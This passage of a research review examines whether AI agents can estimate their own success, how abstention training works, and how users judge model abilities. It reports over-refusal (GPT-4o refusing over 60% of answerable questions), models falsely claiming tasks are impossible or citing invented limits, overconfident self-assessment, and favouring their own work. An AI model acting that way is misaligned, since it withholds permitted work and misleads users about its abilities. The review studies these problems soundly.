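For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the jobs slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished fixes, by 0.02 to 0.09, but none of these differences is statistically significant. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the 95% confidence interval was 0.50 to 0.75 before the work and 0.46 to 0.70 after it. Only one of the paper's seven such intervals lies wholly above 0.5 (Claude Opus 4.5 when looking for bugs, at 0.51 to 0.76), so in the other six cases the ranking may have been no better than chance.

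Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix can mislead a reviewer. For a job involving a dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser, the estimated chance of success before the work was 45%, with a note that the main risk was getting the exact name of an underlying setting wrong. The resulting fix looked sound, and the reviewer gave it an 82% chance after reading it, but it failed.

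The researchers also asked for estimates when the work was 25%, 50% and 75% complete. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, then to 17%, below its true success rate of 27%. The other two models' estimates also fell. The declines were about as large on jobs that succeeded as on jobs that failed, so an engineer who stopped the migration whenever confidence dropped would stop runs that would have succeeded as well as runs that would have failed.

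The Sonnet models in Barkan and colleagues' test, by contrast, became more confident. The working model rated itself in that test, while here a separate session read the record of unfinished work. In both tests, changes in confidence during a job were a poor guide to whether it would succeed.

### Asking for bugs

Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and brought them closer to the true success rates. In one job, a one-line fix for the search function of Open Library, an online book catalogue, failed. A reviewer without this instruction had given it an 85% chance of success. The reviewer told to look for bugs had given it 25%, after finding that another part of the code would drop the new information before it reached the user.

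Lower estimates are an improvement for any overconfident model, but they show better judgment of individual fixes only if they fall more on the fixes that failed. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell about equally, by 11 points on working fixes and 12 on failed ones, and a simple statistical correction of its ordinary estimates gave much better calibration than telling it to look for bugs. Claude Opus 4.5's estimates fell by 8 points on working fixes and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell by 5 and 18. This suggests the instruction helped those two models tell good fixes from bad, but neither result is statistically significant. Looking for bugs also cost more, at $0.52 per job against $0.23.

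Agreement among the three models was not a reliable sign that their prediction was right. Before starting work, all three predicted the same outcome on 87% of jobs, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. When they looked for bugs, they agreed on 44% of jobs and were right on 38% of those.

None of the reviewers could run the code. A migration agent that compares its results with Oracle's has much better evidence than one that only reads its own work, and its estimates may be better too, depending on the quality of the comparison.

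### Choosing when to hand over a question

When a model is asked how confident it is, the percentage it gives may not reflect the information it uses to make choices. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore examines only the choices models make. In its Delegate Game, a model tries to maximise its team's score by either answering a hard question or passing it to a simulated teammate. The model has already seen how often the teammate was right on similar questions, and Ackerman knew from an earlier test which questions each model could answer alone.

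A model that can tell which questions it is able to answer should keep those and pass on the rest. Ackerman measured how well models do this with a partial correlation, which removes the effect of surface features such as a question's topic and length. A score of 0 means the model's choices had no connection with its ability beyond what those features explain, and 1 is the maximum. Many models scored above 0 and newer ones tended to score higher, but the best result across four sets of questions was only 0.3.

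Good delegation should also make the team better than either member alone. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team did this, scoring 5.4 percentage points higher than its better member on science questions and 8.6 points higher on general facts. Most teams scored well below their better member.

Part of the problem was a reluctance to delegate. OpenAI's models, especially GPT-5, tended to answer questions themselves, and some models rarely deferred even to a teammate with a perfect record. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated questions with numerical answers more often than other questions, although they were better than average at the numerical ones.

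Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can predict its own answer. The model sees a question from the earlier test, without its original answer, and is told that the answer was wrong. To do well, it has to work out what it would have said and choose something else. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. The models in both games date from 2024 to August 2025, and newer models have since replaced the leading ones.

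A model may also make poor choices because it has a useful confidence signal but doesn't act on it. Saxena and Upadhyay (2026), in *Nudgeability*, tested how models respond to such a signal by inserting either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" just before the end of a model's reasoning about a question. The model could then continue thinking before it answered or called a search tool. Everything before the inserted sentence was identical, so any difference in what followed came from the sentence.

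Across nine small and medium-sized open models and two sets of questions, a sentence expressing doubt led models to call a tool more often than a confident sentence did, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was between 53 and 70 points. But the changes had little to do with whether the model needed help. A median of 42% of the changed decisions matched the model's ability, 2 points more than if decisions had been changed at random.

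That figure is low partly because of the study's design. The inserted sentence contained no information about the question, so a model that always followed it would do no better than chance. The same model could delegate well if the sentence came from an accurate confidence score. Still, a better model would ignore a sentence that expressed doubt about a question it could answer, and few of these models did. Without the inserted sentence, the models showed some judgement, calling the tool a median of 5.6 points more often on questions they would get wrong than on those they would get right.

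*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) found that showing models their own accuracy scores made almost no difference to how often they attempted work alone and failed. Wang measured 16 models' accuracy in eight subjects, then gave them tasks that combined two subjects. In subjects where a model was weak, it went ahead alone and failed on 60.0% of the task parts. The rate was 60.5% when the prompt included the model's scores and 51.4% when it also included instructions on how to use them. It fell to 14.3% when outside software used the scores to decide which parts the model had to hand over.

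Much of the last drop follows from the design, because the software took away the tasks the model could have failed. The share of task parts that ended with a right answer is more informative. Outside routing raised this share from 37.3% to 47.5% with a helper that was right half the time. About 39% of the handovers were unnecessary because the model would have succeeded alone.

These results need some caution because the models are mostly old and the paper's figures don't always agree. For example, the paper gives 0.937 as the highest failure rate when models worked without their scores, but lists one model at 1.000. The broad pattern, that software made better use of a model's record than the model did, still fits the other evidence.

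Wang also found that every model was overconfident about tasks that combine subjects, with average confidence above 73% and accuracy below 54% for each model. This matters for the Oracle migration, which requires knowledge of two database systems and the company's own rules. A model's record on each part separately may poorly predict how it will do on the whole job.

### Abstaining because the option is there

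Models can also decline to answer too often, and a small change in the prompt can cause this. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models logic questions whose correct answer was either true or false. When the same questions included "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect, and one model wrote that it would use the word as a placeholder for uncertainty.

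The effect almost disappeared on multiple-choice questions with four ordinary options, where accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points. It was also weaker in the larger instruction-trained versions of Google's Gemma models. The small models in Moon's tests reacted similarly when they were offered the option to abstain.

The models could answer some of the questions they abstained on. When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked those questions again, the models got about 66% right, compared with 50% from guessing. A model would get that score if it knew the answers to about a third of the questions and guessed the rest, so many of the abstentions were reasonable.

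Whether the option to abstain helps depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the harder set of questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash got 78.4% right and 21.6% wrong without the option. With it, the model got 53.0% right and 4.6% wrong, and abstained on the remaining 42.4%. The option therefore reduced right answers by 25.4 percentage points and wrong ones by 17. It is worth offering if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times (25.4/17) as much harm as a right one does good.

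The models' explanations were less useful than their abstentions. When Ling and colleagues asked whether the model had been unable to answer or the question had no answer, the models chose the second explanation in at least 94.6% of cases, even though every question had an answer. A user who believed this explanation would look for a flaw in the request when a second attempt or a stronger model might have succeeded.

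### Models from late 2026

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has tested much newer models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in November, including the two in the title, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

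In the November test, models also preferred their own output to better human work. An agent with that bias could declare a migration finished when a person's version would have been better, or keep a task it should hand over. But this result is about judging finished work, so it does not show how well these models predict success before they start.

Earlier evidence on models' bias toward their own work is mixed. On 25 jobs, Kaddour and colleagues found that GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own fixes 23 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's, while Gemini rated GPT's fixes 19 points higher than its own. GPT's fixes worked more often, so both gaps may partly reflect a real difference. All the average ratings were too high, including those each model gave the other's fixes, so a preference for their own work does not explain the models' overconfidence.

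Newer models complete more tasks, which can reduce their overconfidence even if they are no better at judging their own abilities. If a successor to GPT-5.2-Codex gave the same estimates but completed 73% of the jobs, its average estimate would match its success rate, but it could still be just as poor at ranking jobs by how likely it was to complete them. Developers can also train models to assess themselves better, so old results may understate how well a new model can predict its own success.

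An engineer can check a new model by asking it to estimate its chance of success before each job, then recording whether it succeeds. About 100 jobs would show the true success rate to within about 10 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a gap between estimated and actual success as large as those in Kaddour and colleagues' test. Many more jobs are needed to judge whether the model gives higher estimates to the jobs it completes than to those it fails. AUROC measures this, and with 100 jobs the AUROC figures in that test were uncertain by about 0.12 in either direction.

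## How models are trained to decline tasks they cannot do

Developers mostly train language models with scoring that counts an abstention as a failure, so a model that is stuck can score higher by guessing. In 2026, several research groups changed the scoring and trained models to decline many of the tasks they would fail. These models made far fewer errors on the kind of problem they were trained on, and part of the improvement carried over to other kinds. But the models were all small, and the researchers did not test them on long tasks such as a database migration.

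### Why ordinary training rewards guessing

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. For maths and coding, a correct result usually scores 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", scores 0.

If a success scores 1 and a failure or an abstention scores 0, an attempt with a chance p of success scores p on average. Guessing therefore scores better on average than abstaining whenever p is above zero, even if it is only 1%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is why models still make up answers, and compares them to students guessing on a hard exam.

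Many public tests use the same scoring. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited ones that give no credit for expressing uncertainty, including SWE-bench, the source of the bug-fixing jobs in Barkan and colleagues' test. It also notes that human raters often prefer confident answers to hedged ones, which adds to the pressure to guess when developers train on their ratings. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the leading tests are scored, because they think adding a separate test for made-up answers won't solve the problem while the main leaderboards favour guessing.

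*AbstentionBench* offers some evidence for this account. It compared two reasoning models with their versions from before reasoning training, and found that the training had cut abstention on unanswerable questions by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the same training made the models more accurate on answerable questions. In Tülu 3, an open model, abstention mostly improved while developers trained it on example answers and human preferences, then fell after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The reward may not be the only cause, because a model trained only on solvable problems gets no examples where abstaining is right.

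Those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones do better at part of the task. In *Solving Versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) gave six newer models 91 US tax cases, plus altered versions with a necessary figure missing or two statements in conflict. The models could return an empty answer if the facts did not settle the tax due. The four models that were accurate on the original cases generally abstained when a figure was missing. When a case contained a contradiction, such as a couple filing both jointly and separately, they abstained at most 15% of the time and gave the original case's answer without warning 63–76% of the time.

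The same models flagged 75–83% of the contradictions when they were asked, in a separate request, only to check the facts. When answers were blocked if this check found a contradiction, abstention on cases with contradictions rose to 70–83% across all six models. Accuracy on sound cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points. A developer could therefore fix much of this problem with one extra request and no training.

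### What the reward for abstaining decides

A developer can make abstaining worthwhile by giving it a reward c between 0 and 1, where success earns 1 and an error earns 0. An attempt with probability p of success earns p on average, so the model should attempt the task when p is greater than c. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposes a score of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. If the penalty for an error is L, this sets the same threshold as a reward of c = L/(1 + L).

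By choosing c, the developer sets the acceptable risk for every user without knowing how much harm a mistake would do to any of them. In the earlier example, the engineer who can undo mistakes needed a threshold of 0.33, and the one who can't needed 0.9. With c = 0.5, an agent with a 0.4 chance of success would wrongly decline the migration for the first engineer, and an agent with a 0.7 chance would wrongly go ahead for the second.

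### Turning failed attempts into refusals

Guan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Quit*, trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers with basic arithmetic to reach a target. It requires no outside knowledge, so a failure reflects a lack of skill. They first tested five open models that had not been trained on the puzzle, and these almost never declined, however hard the puzzle was. Most of their failed answers looked sound but contained a subtle error, such as using a number twice. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had to reach 0.3 and gave an expression that it claimed equaled 0.3 but that actually equaled 0.6.

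The CaRL method gives +1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering scores better on average than refusing only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being correct. These rewards alone do little to teach refusal to a model that never declines, because reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the model sometimes shows. CaRL therefore turns each wrong attempt into a refusal by keeping the model's working up to the final answer and replacing the answer with an apology and a short summary of progress. It scores this edited version 0. Training then reinforces the versions that score above the average for that puzzle.

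Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a puzzle and gets six right. The two failures produce two refusals, so the ten scores are six of +1, two of −1 and two of 0, with an average of 0.4. A refusal's score of 0 is below that average, so refusing becomes less likely. If only one of the eight attempts is right, the seven failures produce seven refusals and the average is −0.4, so refusing becomes more likely. In general, refusing becomes more likely when fewer than half the attempts succeed, which matches the threshold of 0.5.

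Guan and colleagues measured how often a model that failed a puzzle gave a wrong answer instead of declining. Training cut this rate from 65.5% to 7.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 78.6% to 1.0% for Qwen3-14B. Before training, Qwen3-8B declined 14% of the puzzles in this test and Qwen3-14B declined 8%.

The smaller model's right answers rose slightly, from 59.7% to 61.0% of puzzles, while its wrong answers fell from 26% to under 3%, mostly because it refused instead. When it was trained with the same rewards but without the refusal examples made from failures, it gave a wrong answer on 99% of the puzzles it failed to solve. The larger model did so on 23%, so bigger models may depend less on such examples.

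### Choosing before the attempt

A model trained with CaRL works on a puzzle before declining it. Yang and colleagues instead trained models to decide, before starting a question, whether to attempt it or delegate it to a stronger system. They call this capability self-assessment. They labelled each question by whether the model could solve it before this training, then compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on those labels.

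Supervised training shows a model the desired output and makes that output more likely. In the simplest version, the output was only a label for whether the model could do the task, and the models lost much of the ability they were supposed to assess. On average, they kept 33.7% of their original performance on maths and 19.9% on science. One model, OLMo2-7B, kept only 2.1% on maths and 0.6% on science. The labels also went out of date during training. Qwen3-4B became worse at science questions, but its choices increasingly matched labels that described what it could do before training.

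With reinforcement learning, the model wrote out its reasoning and its choice, then received a reward of +1 if the choice matched the label and −1 if not. These models kept about 100% of their original performance on average, probably because reinforcement learning adjusts outputs the model already produces, and this version also penalised large departures from the original model.

Supervised training can do much less damage to a model's abilities. Having the model write reasons before the label, or limiting how much training could change it, usually preserved most of its ability. But reinforcement learning still produced better choices. The supervised version of Qwen3-4B, described in the first section, made 79% of its choices correctly, compared with 87.8% for the version trained with reinforcement learning.

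A model's choices about which questions to decline can be useful even when the model is weak. When Qwen3-4B answered the maths questions it chose to keep and sent the rest to a much larger model, the pair got 80% right. Qwen3-4B alone got 69%, and the pair got 72% when the same number of questions was picked at random to send. The larger model alone got 86%, so the benefit of the pairing was using the larger model less often.

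The labels also depend on a threshold. A maths problem counted as solvable if at least one of five tries was right. A model with a 13% chance of solving a problem on each try has about an even chance of passing that test, since 1 − 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. The training therefore favours attempting some problems that the model would fail 87% of the time on a single try. Someone who wants a single reliable answer would need a stricter rule.

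### Why training can collapse into always abstaining

Adding a reward for abstaining can stop a model from learning the task at all. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* with a small network in a maze, which could try to reach the goal or go to a safe square that was much easier to reach. When the safe square earned a reward of 0.4, two standard training methods soon produced a network that always went there. With one of the methods, the same thing happened at every reward tested from 0.3 upwards. When the reward was 0.1, the network stopped using the safe square.

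The rule of attempting a task when p exceeds c treats p as fixed, but p changes as a model practises. Early in training, the network reached the goal about 20% of the time, so a safe square worth 0.4 was worth twice as much on average as an attempt, and training moved the network towards the safe square. Once it almost always went there, it had almost no successful attempts to learn from and could not raise p above 0.4. Arora and colleagues proved that the training updates shrink towards zero as a model settles on a single outcome, even a bad one.

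Their method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity for each task:

(1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E)

where S is the chance of success and E is the chance of an error. With c = 0, only success matters, and with c = 1, only avoiding errors does. The logarithm makes rare successes count for much more. Raising S from 1% to 2% improves log S as much as raising it from 50% to 100%, so a model that almost always abstains still gets a strong push from its few successes.

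For each problem, the method samples a group of attempts (32 in the maths tests). It divides a credit of 1 − c among the successes and a credit of c among all attempts that were not errors, then reinforces attempts with above-average credit. In the maths tests, it also added 1 to each divisor to steady the updates when successes were rare.

Suppose the reward for abstaining, c, is 0.4, and 32 attempts produce 2 successes, 10 abstentions and 20 errors. With ordinary rewards, each success is 0.81 above average and each abstention is 0.21 above it. The ten abstentions get a total boost of 2.1 and the two successes get 1.6, so the model drifts towards abstaining. With GracefulRL, the successes get a total boost of 0.41 and the abstentions get 0.07.

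The logarithms in GracefulRL's formula make training less likely to get stuck, but they also allow some guessing. Suppose a model's chance of success on a task is fixed at p, and it can choose only how often to attempt the task. Under ordinary rewards, it should never attempt the task if p is below c. Under GracefulRL's formula, it should still attempt the task (1 − c)/(1 − p) of the time, which is 40% when c = 0.8 and p = 0.5.

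On maths problems, Qwen3-1.7B abstained on every training problem after ordinary training with c = 0.4. With GracefulRL, the same model was answering 21% correctly and abstaining on 58% by the end of training. The main result comes from Qwen3-4B on problems from AIME, a difficult American maths competition for school students. Its error rate was 79.1% at c = 0 and 8.9% at c = 0.8, the most cautious setting, while its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower at c = 0.8.

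That is a large improvement for most users, but the model still guessed more than it should have at c = 0.8. Its success rate was at most 20.9% at c = 0, so it was at most 17.8% at c = 0.8. This means at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right, though it should have answered only when its chance of being right was above 80%. Each abstention earned a reward of 0.8, so the model would have scored 0.8 per problem by never answering, but it scored at most 0.76.

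Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where moves are irreversible, like some of a migration agent's commands. Clearing the board counted as a success, hitting a mine as an error, and surviving without clearing the board as the fallback. A model trained only to win cleared 67.4% of boards and hit a mine on 17.0%. With c = 0.5, the model cleared 77.4% and hit a mine on 6.0%, perhaps because careful play kept it in winnable positions.

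The model trained only to win was much more likely to hit mines late in the game, when a risky move was its best remaining chance of a reward. An agent trained only to finish jobs would have the same incentive near the end of a migration that was going badly.

### Setting the level of caution in the prompt

For the maths tests, Arora and colleagues trained one model to work at five levels of caution. They added a sentence to each problem setting the level of caution, and scored the answer with the matching value of c. For c = 0, the sentence was "Be very optimistic and always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure." For c = 0.8, it was "Be quite careful and avoid guessing." The AIME figures come from this model, prompted with these two sentences.

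This gives the user some control over a decision that the developer would otherwise make for everyone. The engineer with a backup could use a more optimistic sentence than the engineer without one. Earlier attempts were less successful. In Zhang and colleagues' tests of TruthRL, changing the reward for abstaining barely changed how many questions the models answered. The models in Moon's tests hardly responded to a stated threshold.

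The control is still crude. Its highest setting, c = 0.8, is below the 0.9 needed by the engineer who can't undo mistakes. The AIME results also show that the model can answer more often than it should at a given setting, so users would have to measure the error rate at each setting on their own tasks. If a company builds the model into a product, the company may write the sentence itself, which takes the choice away from the user again.

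### Refusing tasks the model could do

A model that declines more often will usually decline some tasks it could have done, which is called over-refusal. *RefusalBench* tested this by adding flaws of different severity to documents and questions. Models should answer despite a minor flaw but decline when the flaw is serious. GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the cases where it should have declined, but it refused over 60% of the questions it should have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones, with a correlation of −0.78.

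Models were even worse at declining for the right reason. When the questions drew on several documents, the best model both declined and named the correct flaw in 47.4% of the cases where it should have declined. The test used models from 2025 or earlier and covered flawed information rather than lack of skill, so it gives only a rough idea of how often a current model would wrongly decline a migration.

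Telling a model to be more cautious doesn't necessarily help it choose which questions to decline. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, let models decline factual questions, then required them to answer the ones they had declined to see how closely refusals matched wrong answers. For five open models, prompts that encouraged caution roughly doubled or tripled the refusal rate in some cases, but on average the models' ability to decline the questions they would get wrong hardly changed.

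If a model is bad at ranking tasks by how likely it is to succeed, making it more cautious mainly adds unnecessary refusals. In the migration, the engineer would have to convert the refused programs by hand or pay someone else to, even though the agent could have converted them correctly.

### False claims of inability

The rewards in CaRL and GracefulRL depend on whether the model declined, not on the reason it gives. Some reasons are accurate. In one example from Arora and colleagues, a model working on a probability problem reached an equation with no whole-number solution, recognised that it had probably made a mistake, and declined. Another response, to a problem about counting coins, cited the "time allowed", although the prompt set no time limit.

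A response can also make a solvable task look impossible. In a Countdown example from Guan and colleagues, the trained model declined a puzzle after reporting that it had found no valid expression equal to 151. The puzzle had a solution, but a user could easily conclude from the report that it didn't. Similarly, Ling and colleagues found that when models abstained, they nearly always gave a problem with the question as the reason, even though every question had an answer.

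Training for other purposes may also lead models to claim that they can't do something they can. Lee (2025), in *State-Dependent Refusal and Learned Incapacity in RLHF-Aligned Language Models*, describes a conversation in which a model analysed various outside organisations but repeatedly claimed that it couldn't analyse its own provider. Lee suggests that training on human feedback taught it to avoid the subject. This evidence is weak because it comes from one 86-turn conversation, and the model may really have lacked some of the information it needed.

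When a model wrongly says it can't do a task, the mistake can be harder to notice than a wrong answer because there is no output to check. The engineer could test for this by asking the agent to attempt a sample of the programs it declined, using a copy of the database.

### How far the training transfers

Training a model to decline one kind of task also helps it decline others, but less. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B before and after Guan and colleagues trained it on Countdown. The last two columns give the share of its failures in which it declined instead of answering wrongly. The shares for AIME and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, are calculated from the paper's accuracy and reliability scores.

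| Task | Right answers before | Right answers after | Failures declined before | Failures declined after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 59.7% | 61.0% | 35% | 93% |
| Sudoku | 46.9% | 46.3% | 11% | 57% |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 58.3% | 0% | 45% |
| AIME 2024 | 75.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 31% |

The model still gave a wrong answer in more than two-thirds of its AIME failures. Transfer can also reduce accuracy, since the larger Qwen3-14B solved 44.9% of the Sudoku puzzles after training, down from 50.8%. Supervised training on correct solutions and refusals transferred much worse. It worked fairly well on Countdown, but on Sudoku the 8B model then refused about 95% of the puzzles and solved none.

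Yang and colleagues found that training models on maths and science to decline tasks they couldn't do also improved their choices about which programming tasks to attempt. They scored these choices with macro-F1, which averages how well a model identifies the tasks it can do and the tasks it can't, with 1 as a perfect score. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B attempted all 722 Python problems. The best training from another subject raised the score on these problems from 0.36 to 0.64 for Qwen3-1.7B and from 0.41 to 0.63 for Qwen3-4B, with no loss of programming ability. Training transferred less well from maths to science for Qwen3-4B, which scored 0.51.

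The models had learned something about their own abilities as well as which problems are hard for everyone. After Yang and colleagues controlled for an unrelated model's performance on each programming problem, the trained models' choices still correlated modestly (0.22 to 0.32) with their own success rates. A general list of difficult problems therefore could not fully replace the training.

GracefulRL's training on maths also affected how models handled the unanswerable questions in *AbstentionBench*. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed and unnecessary abstentions, the trained Qwen3-4B scored 0.677 at its most cautious setting. A standard version of the same model, trained to follow instructions, scored 0.590. The GracefulRL version scored 0.472 at the c = 0.2 setting, so the benefit depended on using a more cautious setting.

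These results do not show that the training would work for a migration agent. The largest model in the three projects had 14 billion parameters, and Arora and colleagues left out coding agents and long jobs because they lacked the computing power. Declining is also harder during a long job, because an agent that is halfway through may have to restore the database before it stops. It therefore needs to learn both when to stop and how to do so safely.

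The training also needs a reliable way to tell success from failure. Countdown puzzles and maths problems have answers that software can check, but many real tasks do not. For the migration, a developer could compare each rewritten program's results with Oracle's, but a weak comparison would reward the wrong behaviour. Training on the early measure in Grynets and colleagues' trial, for example, would have rewarded a model more for doing nothing than for attempting the work.

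## How users form beliefs about what a model can do

No one has yet shown that a model can learn to decline long jobs reliably, so the user often has to judge which tasks are beyond it. In a software migration, an engineer might watch an agent convert a few reports, conclude that it can also handle payroll, and assign it that work. The engineer will learn something about the agent if the payroll programs fail visibly, but will come to trust it more if no one notices the failure.

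Psychologists use the term "mental model" for a person's beliefs about what a system can do and where it fails. In experiments, people can learn within a few dozen attempts where a system fails, if its errors are visible and follow a simple rule. Errors in delegated work often don't meet those conditions.

### Expectations before any results

People tend to start with high expectations of AI. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) gave 203 people sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated their own score and the score of either an AI system or another person. On average, those who never saw the true scores estimated that the AI scored 3.0 points higher than they did, but that other people scored only 0.8 points higher.

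Participants who saw the true scores adjusted their estimates quickly, mostly within four to six sets. But after many sets, they still rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than they rated people who had done about equally well.

Participants also expected an AI's performance to vary less from topic to topic than a person's. If a model's competence is uneven, a user who expects this will infer too much about other areas from its success in one. The experiment was in January 2023, and people's initial expectations may have changed since then.

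### Generalising from one answer to another

Someone who sees a model solve a university physics problem may expect it to manage school arithmetic, but draw no conclusion about its knowledge of Japanese literature. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, call the rule behind such inferences the human generalisation function. It takes a question and the model's answer as input, and outputs the person's estimate of how likely the model is to answer a different question correctly.

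To measure this function, the researchers asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, then showed them how a model had answered another question and let them revise their estimate. They collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks in two public tests, without naming the models.

Most randomly chosen pairs of questions left people's estimates unchanged, so the researchers increasingly picked pairs that seemed likely to change them. They trained BERT, a small language model, on the survey answers, and it predicted which pairs would change people's estimates with an AUROC of 0.81. For random pairs, it predicted that a change was 46% likely on average after a wrong answer and 32% likely after a right one, so people seem to learn more from errors than from successes.

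The inferences were often wrong. For example, after people saw Meta's Llama-2 70B answer an economics question about spending and saving, they became more confident that it could solve a simple arithmetic problem, which it got wrong. The model also worked out a football player's position after a series of swaps, then failed on an almost identical question.

### How a better model can do worse

These mistakes matter because people use their beliefs to choose which tasks to delegate. Vafa and colleagues define a model's performance on the tasks people give it as

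Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x))

where f is the model, x is a question, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The term h(x | f) is the share of the delegated questions that are question x. An ordinary benchmark uses a fixed mix of questions, but here the mix depends on the model, because people give different questions to different models.

In one example, a basic model answers every arithmetic question correctly and gets everything else wrong. A more capable model also answers every multivariable calculus question correctly, but none on single-variable calculus, which students usually learn first. A user correctly gives the basic model only arithmetic, but assumes the more capable model can do all maths and gives it all three kinds of question.

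Suppose there are 100 questions of each kind. The basic model receives 100 questions and gets them all right, so its performance is 1. The more capable model receives 300 and gets 200 right, so its performance is 0.67, even though it is at least as good on every question.

Whether the user is worse off with the more capable model depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth −L, the basic model is worth 100 and the more capable one is worth 200 − 100L. The more capable model is the better choice when L = 0.5, where it is worth 150, but not when L = 9, where it is worth −700.

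Vafa and colleagues proved that this reversal is possible for any such pair of models, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof shows only that some way of choosing tasks would produce the reversal, so they used the survey to estimate how closely people's beliefs would match the performance of eight real models.

Let b be a person's belief that the model will answer a question correctly. The question scores b if the model was right and α(1 − b) if it was wrong. The overall score is the total divided by the highest possible total, so perfect beliefs score 1. A larger α gives more weight to the questions the model got wrong. Each α corresponds to a user who delegates only when b is at least α/(1 + α), the earlier threshold formula with α in place of L. The table shows the scores of four of the models at different thresholds.

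| Threshold | Alpaca 7B | Llama-2 70B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 had the best score of the eight models at thresholds of 50% and 90%, but the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the tasks people choose for them, because a short interaction makes people overconfident in the model.

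But the reversal is small. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers the model gets wrong. The scores imply that people would give GPT-4 about a 62% chance of being right on questions it got wrong, compared with about 61% for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Dividing by the highest possible score also means that GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes.

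The scores are stronger evidence that people struggle to predict where any of these models will fail. A person who gave every question a 50% chance would score 0.5 with every model. At the three higher thresholds, the scores for all eight models were well below that.

The beliefs in this comparison were BERT's estimates, each based on a single observed answer. The models are also old, and developers have long since replaced even the strongest, GPT-4. Experiments from 2026 have tested how people revise their beliefs over many observations, but they used scripted systems, so they can't show how well people predict the failures of current models.

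### Revising beliefs and choosing what to delegate

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) studied 240 people who used one AI assistant for three tasks. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each of ten rounds per task, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the assistant's chance of being right in the next round.

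Participants' beliefs about the assistant's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. If one participant's estimate was 10 percentage points higher than another's at the end of a task, it was about 3 points higher at the start of the next.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the tasks were unrelated. That standard seems too strict for real models, since a model that is better at one task is often better at others too. But even reasonable carry-over can mislead users when a model's abilities are very uneven.

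Within each task, participants revised their estimates in the right direction but only about half as far as Bayes' rule, the standard rule for learning from evidence, would suggest. In the researchers' version of the rule, the change after each result is

(result − current belief)/(n + t)

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, t is the number of results seen so far, including the latest, and n is the number of earlier results that the person's starting belief is worth. Suppose a person starts at 70% and n is 9. After one failure, the rule lowers the estimate by 0.7/10, or 7 points, to 63%. A typical participant would have lowered it to about 66.5%. The researchers worked out n from each participant's own account of how a success or a failure would change their estimate, so people moved less than their own answers implied.

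These beliefs strongly influenced delegation. In the researchers' statistical model, an estimate 10 points higher raised the odds of delegating by about 21%, while 10 points more confidence in one's own ability lowered them by about 14%. After accounting for the impression users had formed of the assistant on the previous task, its accuracy on that task had no detectable effect on their starting beliefs.

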